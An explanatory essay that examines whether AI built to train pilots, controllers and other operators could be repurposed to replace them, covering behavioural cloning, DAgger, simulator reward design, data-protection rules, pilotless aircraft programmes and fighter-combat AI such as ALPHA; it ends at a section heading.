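# AI that trains human operators, and whether it leads to AI that replaces them

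## How an AI built to train operators could come to do their job

Operators are people who control a system in real time, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons and power station control room staff. Because their mistakes can kill, they learn much of the job on simulators, which copy the equipment and its surroundings. This training takes a lot of human labour, with people playing the voice on the radio or the enemy while an instructor watches, corrects and grades. AI systems now do some of this work. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are building AI into the simulators used to train nuclear plant staff, according to *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, one of several reports on such products that the trade publisher Halldale ran in 2026.

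An AI that teaches a job may contain some knowledge of how to do it. It matters in practice how much it contains and whether that would help a machine do the work alone, because if training systems are a stage on the way to autonomy, each new AI tutor is an early sign of a change in who flies the aircraft or runs the plant.

### The parts AI plays in training

Some AI is part of the simulated environment. A pilot in a flight simulator needs an air traffic controller to talk to. Halldale's *AI-Powered ATC Integration Coming to Flight Simulators* reported in June 2026 that ELITE Simulation Solutions is developing AI-driven air traffic control for its whole range of simulators.

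Fighter pilots practise against simulated enemy aircraft flown by a computer, and researchers have used machine learning to make those aircraft react more like a real adversary. Most of the work reviewed in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) aimed to improve pilot training, but the survey found that such opponents were still far from ready for instructors to use every day.

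A tutor watches a trainee perform, finds errors and gives feedback. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2022), Guevarra, Das and colleagues trained a model to copy a pilot holding a steady heading and altitude. The system then shows students on screen how far their control movements differ from the model's.

An examiner judges a performance against a standard. Astrom Training Solutions has introduced an AI-assisted framework that links pilots' assessments to remedial training, according to Halldale's *EATS News* (November 2026). Other developers deliberately avoid grading. Simvidence, a platform for reviewing simulator sessions, picks out moments when a pilot's face, voice or gaze departs from that pilot's own baseline, and leaves the assessment to the instructor. "We're just reading the signs," one of its developers, Krisztian Makai, says in Halldale's *AI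 Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training*. Software like this could do its work without being able to fly, but a computer opponent would need that ability.

### What training might leave behind

Anyone who trains operators with AI may acquire, as a by-product, four things that the builder of an autonomous system would otherwise have to make from scratch: a simulated environment, demonstration data, a marking scheme that can serve as a reward function, and working skill at the task.

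The simulated environment would give a machine somewhere to practise. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to score higher. The rule that turns performance into the score is the reward function; the model's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of robots trained in simulation, give the aim in a standard form. For a system that can observe its whole situation it comes to

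$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $\pi(s_t)$ the action the policy chooses there, and $R$ the reward function. The factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Learning like this involves a great many mistakes, which is why researchers do it in simulation.

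An ordinary training simulator is poorly suited to training an AI. At the college of NATS, the British air traffic control company, trainees speak their instructions aloud to a "pseudo-pilot", a person who plays the crews of the simulated aircraft (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). A learning algorithm may need many thousands of hours of simulated traffic, run faster than real time, and it needs to issue instructions as data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets those needs. A digital twin is a simulation fitted to data from one particular real system, here the airspace of the London Area Control Centre. This one draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so that a year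 passes in about a week, and runs the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times real speed. A learning agent gives clearances and receives reward signals through a software interface.

Demonstration data, the records of what a person saw and did, open another route. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the action an expert would take in each situation, then lets the model act. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the procedure: collect demonstrations, for instance from a human operator's logs; choose a form for the model; choose a measure of the discrepancy between its actions and the expert's; and fit the model to make that discrepancy small. With squared difference as the measure, which is what Guevarra and colleagues used, the cloned policy is

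$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - \pi_e(s_i) \rVert^2$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the recorded situations and $\pi_e(s_i)$ is what the expert did in each. In words: of all the policies the model could represent, take the one with the smallest average mismatch.

This formula doesn't test whether the expert was right. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that a perfect copy of flawed demonstrations has the same flaws. This is a particular problem for training records, since many of them show beginners. Disagreement between experts is also a problem. Suppose one controller separates two aircraft by turning the first to the left, and another, in the same situation, turns it to the right. The squared error is then smallest for a model that turns it neither way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods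 for robots, warns of this kind of averaging between incompatible strategies. But training records have one advantage over operational logs, because people use simulators to rehearse engine failures and plant emergencies that seldom happen in service.

A marking scheme could supply the reward function, which is often the hardest part to write. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with a language model that answers medical questions. Each question comes with a checklist of criteria $c_j$ and weights $w_j$. A second language model decides which criteria an answer meets ($c_j = 1$) or misses ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share:

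$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a variant that worked better, the judging model reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score. A model trained this way on human-written checklists from HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, scored 34.8% on HealthBench questions it had not seen. The same model scored 23.9% when its reward was a plain rating from 1 to 10. Some of that gain may come from the training's similarity to the test, because HealthBench also grades with physicians' checklists.

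They also found that a fixed list of generic criteria, identical for every question, did worse than checklists specific to each question. This bears more directly on operators, because their training tends to grade broad competencies such as "planning" or "safety". Carvell and colleagues plan to work around this problem by having air traffic instructors write detailed reports on how AI agents handle simulated traffic. The researchers turn the comments into numerical reward functions, and the instructors then judge the behaviour those functions produce.

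The most direct way a training AI could come to do an operator's job is by using the skill it already has. A tutor that corrects a trainee by computing the right control movement already has a policy for the task, and so does an AI opponent that can outfly the trainee. In principle, an engineer could connect either to a real aircraft.

### Why a good copy can still fail

An AI tutor computes what it would have done in each situation, but the student flies the aircraft, so the tutor's errors never reach it. An AI that flies the aircraft itself is in a closed loop, meaning that its own actions change the situations it faces next. If a policy cloned from recordings of an expert makes a small error, it ends up slightly off the expert's path, in a situation that the recordings cover less well, where its next error is likely to be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*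 (2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the system under control is stable.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy for a small drone by behavioural cloning on about 5.5 million frames of an expert controller flying through simulated forests. On recordings kept back from training, the policy's typical error in commanded speed was only 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its simulated missions.

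Lee found the cause by swapping inputs. Replacing the camera image or the goal with one from another moment changed the policy's output by about 0.01 metres per second, while replacing its record of the previous command changed the output by 0.85. The policy had learned to repeat its previous command, which is nearly always correct in recordings of smooth flight but useless in actual flight. Further training on situations the drone had flown into, each labelled with the expert's response, raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions. Adding a separate safety layer that overrode dangerous commands raised it to 52.2%.

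The failed model would probably have taught badly too, because given a student's last command as input, it would have recommended continuing to do the same thing. Anyone choosing a tutor by how closely it matched expert recordings would still have rated the model excellent.

Success in a simulated closed loop leaves one more hurdle, the simulation gap: the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation meets the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

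$$G = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \rvert$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy $\pi$ can expect in each setting. Simulators only approximate friction, turbulence or a draining battery, and a policy can score well by exploiting the approximations. Simulated people are a particular weak point, since they usually follow simple, predefined patterns. A human trainee can be told that the simulator feels wrong near the ground and allow for it; a learning algorithm will treat the fault as a fact about flying. Still, the gap is not fatal. The simulator need not be exact if the policy tolerates the differences, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite policies, trained in simulation, that went on to beat human champions at drone racing. No AI tutor was necessary for that.

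### The steps from assistance to full autonomy

Most automation falls between helping a person and replacing one. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale of this range in 1978, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces it. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the human has no part.

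Among later scales, the car industry's has six levels, from no automation to a vehicle that can drive anywhere a person can. For AI agents, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts five levels that describe the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. The top level does not always mean the same thing. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), people still check the software's decisions on a regular schedule under "full automation". In the strict sense, full autonomy means that no human makes or approves individual decisions or stands by to take over.

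Shneiderman objects to such ladders because they imply that more automation always means less human control, when a good design can have plenty of both. An earlier refinement divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. This division is useful for describing air traffic control, where analysis is partly automated but people still choose the action. Carvell and colleagues describe current tools as predicting flight paths and identifying possible conflicts, but not suggesting what to do about them.

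An AI tutor that works only in a simulator does not fall on these scales, because it has no authority over a real system. If the same model were moved into a cockpit and allowed to suggest one action at a time, it would be at level 4. The higher levels differ in how much authority people give it.

### The case that training AI leads nowhere near the controls

The opposing view is at least as strong, because spotting a trainee's error can be much easier than controlling the system. An alarm that sounds when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude needs only one measurement and one limit. Even the tutor of Guevarra and colleagues, which contains a model pilot, flags an error whenever the student's pitch or roll differs from the model's by more than a set threshold, a test so coarse that a mediocre model pilot could support it.

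The closest measurements of how judging compares with doing come from language models working on mathematics, so they apply to control only by analogy. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checking their own solutions judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), using only 31 problems, found that skill at writing proofs barely predicted overall skill at judging them (rank correlation 0.21), but the correlation was 0.78 for one part of judging, rejecting invalid proofs. This complicates the objection, because a tutor's job is to find errors.

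Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one when many answers are acceptable, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues, and there are usually many safe ways to route a set of aircraft. When at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 air traffic exercises for Carvell and colleagues, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, which is real agreement but well short of unanimity. The objection is therefore stronger for tutors that catch simple, measurable slips than for one that could mark like an experienced instructor.

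The main barriers to replacing operators may be safety approval and liability rather than the AI's skill. Pepper and colleagues consider agents that approximate human controllers in routine traffic far more achievable than certified use in live operations, and they name safety assurance as the biggest barrier. Regulators have published general principles for machine learning in air traffic management but no detailed standards, and nobody has settled whether a digital twin and the agent trained in it need approval separately or together. Rare events such as radio failures and airspace incursions remain future work for the twin. Liability is a further obstacle because somebody has to answer for the decision after an accident, and simulator training doesn't settle who that is once there is no licensed operator. If these are the real barriers, AI tutors could become universal without replacing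 any operators.

However, training institutions do hold the standards by which regulators already accept human beings, and these bear on certification. Carvell and colleagues adapted a regulator-certified course for new controllers and gave AI agents its exam. By August 2025, one agent was satisfactory in everything except safety. This moved a marking scheme from training people towards assessing AI for operational work. The digital twin has moved in the other direction, since the researchers built it to develop AI agents and Pepper and colleagues now propose using its scenario generator and replay functions to teach human controllers.

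Only the first kind of transfer supports the claim. Whether a case from aviation, the military, medicine or industry supports it depends on which of the four things carried over, and in which direction. A shared technique does not count as a transfer, since a tutor and an autopilot can both use behavioural cloning without sharing a simulator, a set of records, a marking scheme or a trained model.

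## Flight tutors built from a copy of the instructor

The idea of copying a pilot is more than thirty years old. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log what a person did with the controls and the state of the aircraft at that moment. Three people each flew the same short trip 30 times in a simulated Cessna. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew out, turned back, lined up with the runway and landed. The flights produced about 90,000 logged events.

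The researchers fed the logs to an induction program, which looks for rules that reproduce a set of examples. They divided the flight into seven stages and built a separate decision tree for each control in each stage. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, on values such as airspeed or rate of climb, that ends in a setting for the elevators or the throttle. Pilots have different habits, so each autopilot copied one pilot. The team then turned the trees into program code and switched the simulator to autopilot. The autopilots flew the whole route and landed.

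Some copies flew more smoothly than the pilots they were built from, which researchers called the clean-up effect. A pilot's momentary lapses are scattered at random, so the learning program averages them out, but it reproduces a bad habit that the pilot repeats on every flight.

The early copies were also brittle, because their rules suited one particular route. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut had their program learn the goals a pilot sets separately from the control skill needed to reach them. The program could then reuse manoeuvres it had learned on a route that also included new ones. They also had to correct for human reaction time, since each logged action was the pilot's response to a situation seen a moment earlier.

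*Behavioural Cloning*, an account of this work from the same research group at the University of New South Wales, recommends the method both for building automatic controllers and for teaching people. It mentions the cost of training a Boeing 747 pilot and what airlines could save by shortening the course or rejecting unsuitable candidates early. But the people in the 1992 experiment flew only to supply data and received no training.

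Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London began publishing work on an "Intelligent Autopilot System" in 2016. A human pilot demonstrated tasks in a simulator, small neural networks learned to reproduce the pilot's control inputs, and a conventional program chose which network to use at each moment. Baomar and Bentley started with ordinary flying and later covered engine failures, fires, rejected take-offs and emergency landings.

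### A tutor that can hold a heading

Guevarra and colleagues built a flight tutor from a model trained to imitate qualified pilots. The pilots flew 25 trials of 30 seconds each in the simulator X-Plane, for a total of 12.5 minutes. In each trial, the pilot flew in clear weather towards a target direction up to 30 degrees either side of the starting heading, while keeping the aircraft level. The researchers used these records to train the model to predict the pilot's pitch and roll inputs on the yoke. They then let the model fly, and ended the training once its average heading error over ten trials stopped falling.

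A model of good flying doesn't show which of a student's deviations from it matter, so Guevarra and colleagues recorded students flying badly and asked pilots to write critiques. The two main mistakes were letting altitude and airspeed wander and overshooting the target heading. The tutor detects the first with a threshold on pitch and the second with a threshold on roll, both set by hand. When the student crosses either threshold, the screen shows one line for the student and one for the model, and the student tries to bring them together. The researchers do not say how many pilots they copied, and they left for later work the question of whether the feedback helps students.

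The model in this tutor can pilot the simulated aircraft towards a chosen heading without a student. But a company building a pilotless aircraft would gain nothing from it, because the model has never learned to climb, land, talk on the radio or fly in cloud, and ordinary autopilots have held heading and altitude for decades.

The team wants to add climbs and turns, and to replace cloning with reinforcement learning so that the tutor can discover ways of flying that the pilots never showed it. The tutor could then become more skilled than the instructor. This would require a reward function, and developing the tutor would be much more like developing an autopilot.

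### Why copied pilots drift

Demonstrations of half a minute also hide the main weakness of a copied pilot, which is that its errors accumulate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how badly this can go, using a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a flight lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that, in the situations the expert meets, the copy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step. Then

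$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy, $\pi^*$ the expert, and $J$ now stands for total expected cost, so that lower is better.

The square comes from multiplying how often the copy goes wrong by how long it stays wrong. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$. The chance that the copy makes a mistake while still on the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon = 0.1$, or one flight in ten. The mistake puts it in situations the recordings never covered, where in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. If the mistake comes right at the start, all 100 steps are bad, and 100 bad steps in one flight out of ten averages 10 per flight.

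Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a copy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
4. Add the labelled situations to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

If the resulting policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

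$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can put things right at once, $u$ is about 1. The same numbers then give 0.1 bad steps per flight, a hundred times fewer.

The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because the two values of $\epsilon$ measure different things. An error rate of 0.001 is much easier to reach on an expert's flights than in the situations the copy's own mistakes lead to. The corrective training in Lee's drone experiment was a form of DAgger. Even after it, the policies' error in the situations they got themselves into stayed near 0.5 metres per second, far above the cloned policy's error on the expert's recordings. A second round lowered the success rate from 21.1% to 12.8%. The other condition is that mistakes are recoverable.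 A wrong roll input does very little harm at 5,000 feet, but just above the runway it may destroy the aircraft, and $u$ is then large.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the squared growth isn't inherent in copying. The growth can be linear, without any corrective labelling, if the training uses logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. This assumes, among other things, that the model can represent the expert exactly.

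Flight controls move continuously, however, and the theoretical results for continuous actions are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that, if the system being controlled may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth in error. The paper also suggests a way around this, which is to use expert data spread out enough to cover the area around the ideal path.

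*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) presents a practical way to get such data. The researchers add random noise to each of the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the recordings show how the expert brings the system back. They proved that this prevents the exponential growth without repeated rounds of labelling, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. On a simulated running robot, the method did as well as the more elaborate ones that go back to the expert for more labels.

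### What a corrected mistake might be worth

None of the studies tested this directly, but their results suggest that records of trainees being corrected may be more useful for building an autonomous pilot than the same number of records of flawless flights. A record of a perfect approach to the runway contains almost no information about what to do when the aircraft is 200 feet too high and losing speed. Students regularly get into that position, and if the instructor then takes the controls, the log shows how the instructor recovered.

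This inference is tentative for several reasons. Instructors give much of their correction in speech, and someone would still have to translate "watch your speed" into a control movement. DAgger also requires the machine's own mistakes, which may not resemble a student's. Lee's drone failed because it kept repeating its last command, and beginners seldom fail that way. Finally, if noise works as well as Zhang and colleagues found, a company could pay a few experienced pilots to fly with artificial disturbances and would not need training records.

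Guevarra and colleagues used the badly flown student flights and the pilots' critiques of them to decide which errors the tutor should flag. The model that does the flying learned only from the pilots' demonstrations.

### What the commercial systems collect

Commercial training systems gather simulator records on a far larger scale. CAE, a Canadian company that makes flight simulators and trains airline pilots, sells a system called CAE Rise that collects data from simulator sessions and helps instructors assess pilots more objectively. CAE markets it to airlines as a way to find gaps in their pilots' skills. A large archive of these records, with each flight linked to a mark, would contain demonstration data and a marking scheme, both of which an autopilot builder might want. AI debriefing tools that track a pilot's face, voice and gaze are less useful for building an autopilot, because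 those signals show how the pilot is coping rather than what the aircraft should have done.

Engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin have built a flight instructor that works from written manuals and standards instead of copying a pilot. In *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models*, Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to the manual for the Cessna 172 and to handbooks and test standards from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The software chooses the document that fits the manoeuvre, selects the relevant measurements, works out an acceptable range for each and checks whether the student stayed inside it. The team wanted to avoid the work that went into older tutors, which needed engineers and pilots to write rules by hand for every aircraft and manoeuvre. They also thought collecting expert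 flights took too much work, and gave the tutor of Guevarra and colleagues as an example of how little such systems cover.

The researchers tested the instructor on recordings of one take-off and one landing, running each model 70 times on both. The best version scored 71.16%. The scoring was fairly generous, since it gave 15 points for finding the right manual and 4 for each relevant measurement. With five measurements, a system could get 43% of the marks just for picking the right manual. The errors were basic. In one case the software invented an upper speed limit of 65 knots where the documents gave 120, and it often missed that a descent should have a negative vertical speed. All four models date from 2024 and the newest did best, so a current model would probably make fewer of these errors.

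Even with a much better model, this instructor could only assess flights. It reads one sample of flight data every two seconds, and the best version took 38 seconds on average to finish an assessment. It outputs a set of ranges and a judgement on each, with no control movements that could be used to fly an aircraft. However, the team has started collecting a pilot's assessments of recorded flights and proposes building a large set of flights with expert evaluations, which could be used to develop a reward function.

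This design is commercially attractive because a company can extend it to a new aircraft by uploading another manual. If tutors of this type dominate the market, AI flight instruction could become common while the tutors themselves have less and less flying skill.

### Who may reuse a pilot's data

Airlines already record nearly everything their aircraft do, and pilots have accepted this with conditions. European rules require airlines to monitor flight data on larger aeroplanes through non-punitive programmes that protect the source of the data. In the United States, the FAA may not use data from an airline's approved monitoring programme to take action against its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Agreements with pilots' unions often go further and allow only a named gatekeeper, typically a union representative, to identify a flight's crew.

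These protections, a response to the fear of discipline, govern who may find out about a pilot's mistake. They don't cover whether a company may train a machine on an anonymous recording. They also apply to real flights, while simulator records depend more on contracts between the training company, the airline and the pilots, and these contracts are seldom public.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A simulator record linked to a named pilot is personal data, and building that pilot's replacement looks like a different purpose from assessing the pilot. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous records, so a training company could probably use anonymised sessions to develop an autopilot unless a contract or union agreement forbids it.

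Anonymising the records can make them less useful, though, if it removes the details that show who was flying well. Sullivan and colleagues describe an attempt to learn from US Air Force training flights in the T-6, a propeller-driven trainer. The data had no labels for the pilot's expertise or whether a manoeuvre was correct. The researchers had some success cleaning up the data but reported no progress in classifying or evaluating the manoeuvres.

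Good recordings can be scarce even for an aircraft manufacturer. *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024) uses a limited set of expert manoeuvres from Turkish Aerospace, which were made for the purpose rather than drawn from an archive of training sessions. To get enough examples for cloning, the researchers extracted the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates and had a conventional controller reproduce the same motions on an open-source aircraft model under many different flight conditions.

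### Pilotless aircraft that grew out of the autopilot

Public information about certification work suggests that the firms closest to selling a pilotless aircraft rely mainly on conventional autopilot engineering, not on recordings of pilots. Copying pilots is therefore probably not the main way to build one.

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, began with an advanced autopilot for the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engined utility aircraft. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the autopilot supplements the pilot, stays engaged from taxi to landing, and has to meet a higher reliability standard than a normal one. The company has spent eight years working within existing regulations. Airliners were landing automatically decades before anyone trained a neural network on a pilot's control movements. In The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, Rose, the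 chief executive, explains that the company persuaded the FAA that the standards for automatic landing in zero visibility, written for wide-body jets, can scale down to a Caravan.

Merlin, another American firm, does use machine learning, but to interpret spoken instructions from air traffic control. Its system also has a flight control computer that directs the aircraft's path, and *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) doesn't mention machine learning in that component. In August 2026 both components passed the third stage of a software review by New Zealand's aviation authority. This stage checks that developers have tested the software against requirements agreed earlier. The language processing needed a separate agreement on what evidence the regulator would accept.

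That separate agreement may partly explain why these companies have kept learned control out of the cockpit. An engineer can trace a conventional control law back to a written requirement, but this is much harder with a network specified only to fly like some pilots. Military programmes face different approval rules and have let learned policies fly fighter jets. The companies may also use pilots' recordings in ways they haven't published, such as to test their software.

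By late 2026 several of these aircraft could fly a whole trip automatically under human supervision. Joby Aviation says that in September a Caravan it had converted flew almost 3,200 miles from California to North Carolina, in several legs, without the safety pilot on board touching the controls (Daleo 2026, *Joby Autonomous Caravan Flies Cross-Country Without Pilot Input*). In October Reliable Robotics began flying at Albuquerque's main airport in a three-year federal programme meant to collect data for future certification standards (Daleo 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The company's system is designed to handle every phase of flight while a remote pilot supervises (Ryan 2026, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*). Reliable Robotics had already flown a Caravan with nobody on board for 12 minutes in November 2023, with a supervisor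 50 miles away (DroneXL 2026).

Military customers are paying for some of the next steps. According to Goldstein's *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force*, the US Air Force agreed to buy Reliable's system for tests on an uncrewed Caravan starting in mid-2026. Ryan's (2026) *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* reports that Merlin received an $8.9 million order in November that moves its system for the C-130J transport towards ground tests and flight demonstrations.

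Civil approval is further off. Merlin's system does not yet have final certification. Reliable expects its first certificate, which will still require a pilot in the cockpit, in 18 to 24 months, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026). Rose estimates that flights without a pilot on board are at least three years away.

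## Computer opponents for fighter pilots and the autonomous jets that followed

A computer opponent for fighter pilots, unlike a flight tutor, needs many of the same skills as an autonomous fighter: it has to manoeuvre, react to what the pilot does, and judge when to fire and when to run. If AI built for training leads to autonomy anywhere, it is most likely to do so in air combat. Between 2015 and 2026, air combat software went from beating pilots in simulators to flying real F-16s, but most of the steps came from programmes whose managers wanted autonomous aircraft from the start.

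### ALPHA and its genetic fuzzy trees

In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and former instructor in adversary tactics, flew simulated fighters against a program called ALPHA. He had flown against computer opponents since the early 1980s, and he easily beat the one the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had been using. He never shot down an ALPHA aircraft, and ALPHA shot him down every time. Reilly (2016), in *Beyond video games*, quotes him as saying that sessions against it left him "drained and mentally exhausted".

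Psibernetix, a small company founded by the engineer Nicholas Ernest, built ALPHA with AFRL. Its primary objective at the time was to play the enemy for pilots training in AFSIM, a simulation of modern air combat, according to *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016).

ALPHA runs on fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no categories with degrees. An enemy aircraft at a certain distance might count as "close" to degree 0.25 and as "medium" to degree 0.75. If-then rules connect these descriptions to decisions. In a common version of the method, each rule $k$ proposes a value $y_k$, the rule's weight $w_k$ is the degree to which its conditions hold, and the output is the weighted average

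$$y = \frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

ALPHA rates how defensive each of its aircraft should be towards each threat on a scale from 0 to 100. In a hypothetical example, one rule sets this rating at 90 for a close enemy turning towards the aircraft, and another sets it at 50 for a medium-range enemy doing the same. If the enemy is certainly turning in, and its range counts as 25% close and 75% medium, the rating is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60.

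The difficulty is that a single fuzzy controller needs a rule for every combination of its inputs, so $n$ inputs with $m$ categories each require $m^n$ rules. ALPHA has more than 150 inputs, which at three categories each would require more than $10^{71}$ rules.

A fuzzy tree reduces the number of rules by splitting the decision into many smaller ones, each with its own fuzzy system and only a few inputs. ALPHA's branch for defensiveness has two layers. The first uses the distance to the enemy and the altitudes of both aircraft to calculate the threat's effective range. The second combines that range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn. With three categories per input, each layer needs 27 rules, so the branch needs 54, compared with 243 for a single system with all five inputs. The drawback is that the designer may put inputs in separate branches when they matter in combination.

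The tree is "genetic" because a training program called EVE evolved it. EVE generated many versions of ALPHA, had each one fight in its own copy of the simulation, then bred the highest scorers with each other and repeated the process. EVE and the simulations ran on a $500 desktop computer. The early versions of ALPHA fought AFRL's old controller, and later ones fought frozen copies of ALPHA itself.

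Besides scoring kills, misses and losses, EVE subtracted points throughout the fight for each ALPHA aircraft's defensiveness, which favoured versions that stayed out of danger. Without this penalty, a narrow escape would have scored as well as a safe win. Such caution suits a training opponent, because real enemy pilots want to live, and it would also suit an uncrewed fighter that has to return.

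The resulting tactics were fairly sophisticated. In one fight, two of ALPHA's four aircraft climbed and spread out to the flanks. One fired from a range at which the enemy could escape only by turning away. That turn cut off the enemy's best escape route from the other flanking aircraft, which then fired two missiles to kill it.

Colonel Lee's defeat is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the mission that Ernest and Cohen analyse, ALPHA had four aircraft against two. All the aircraft performed identically, but ALPHA had fewer missiles with a shorter range, and only its opponents had support from an airborne radar plane. In-house testers used a simple interface that gave them what Ernest and Cohen call "modest, but reasonable" control, so clumsy controls may explain some of the human losses. Lee was also one of the paper's six authors and had helped to improve the program he was assessing.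 The paper gives no tally of wins and leaves formal results for later. Reilly reports that ALPHA went on to beat other experts, even when handicapped in speed and turning.

ALPHA's developers had three of the four things that a training system might leave behind: a simulation that ran as fast as the processor allowed, a reward function, and working skill. They did not train ALPHA on recordings of pilots. Instead, Colonel Lee worked out tactics with Psibernetix, and the programmers entered his advice as if-then rules, so the know-how of someone who trained fighter pilots still ended up in a machine that could fight.

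But ALPHA came from drone research. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014) describes a forerunner called LETHA, which used genetic fuzzy systems to develop controllers for future autonomous combat aircraft. Ernest's graduate work on simulated ground-attack drones led the Air Force Research Laboratory to take up the method for air combat. Ernest and Cohen write that ALPHA was ultimately meant to help crewed and uncrewed fighters work together in mixed teams. Reilly calls it a research tool for that purpose and does not describe pilot training as its main use.

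Engineers can also translate the design's fuzzy rules into formal logic and check that they respect a given safety property from every possible starting condition. This selling point makes more sense for a weapon than for a training opponent whose missiles are simulated. However, no public account describes ALPHA flying a real aircraft, and it was far from ready to do so. It fought only beyond visual range, with no ground targets and nobody to escort, and the simulated aircraft did not match any particular real one.

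### A Chinese opponent that learned from its pilots

ALPHA practised mainly against itself, but the Chinese air force reportedly has a simulator opponent that improves by fighting its trainees. The evidence is a June 2021 article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. English-speaking readers know the article mainly through Global Times, another state outlet.

TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* relays claims that the opponent had been in use for "years" and gathered data from every session. Fang Guoyu, a group leader in an air force brigade, said that it was easy to beat at first. He said he later narrowly won with a carefully planned tactic, and the AI beat him with the same tactic in the next session. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* adds that pilots from the brigade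 developed the system with unnamed research institutes. PLA Daily did not describe the scenarios, though the context suggests close-range fighting.

If the story is accurate, ordinary training was producing demonstration data for a fighting machine. A dogfight between similar aircraft is nearly symmetrical, so a record of how the pilot won also shows what the machine could do next time. These records would have an advantage over recordings of pilots fighting each other because, like the expert corrections in DAgger, they cover the situations where this particular machine makes mistakes.

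One repeated tactic is weak evidence of learning, though. The AI might have found the manoeuvre by itself, or its developers might have added it between sessions. A military newspaper also has reasons to make its air force's technology look impressive, and no outsider has tested the system. TWZ suggests that programs like this could help lead to uncrewed combat aircraft, which is plausible, but there is no public evidence that this one was installed in a drone.

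### AlphaDogfight and a virtual enemy in a real sky

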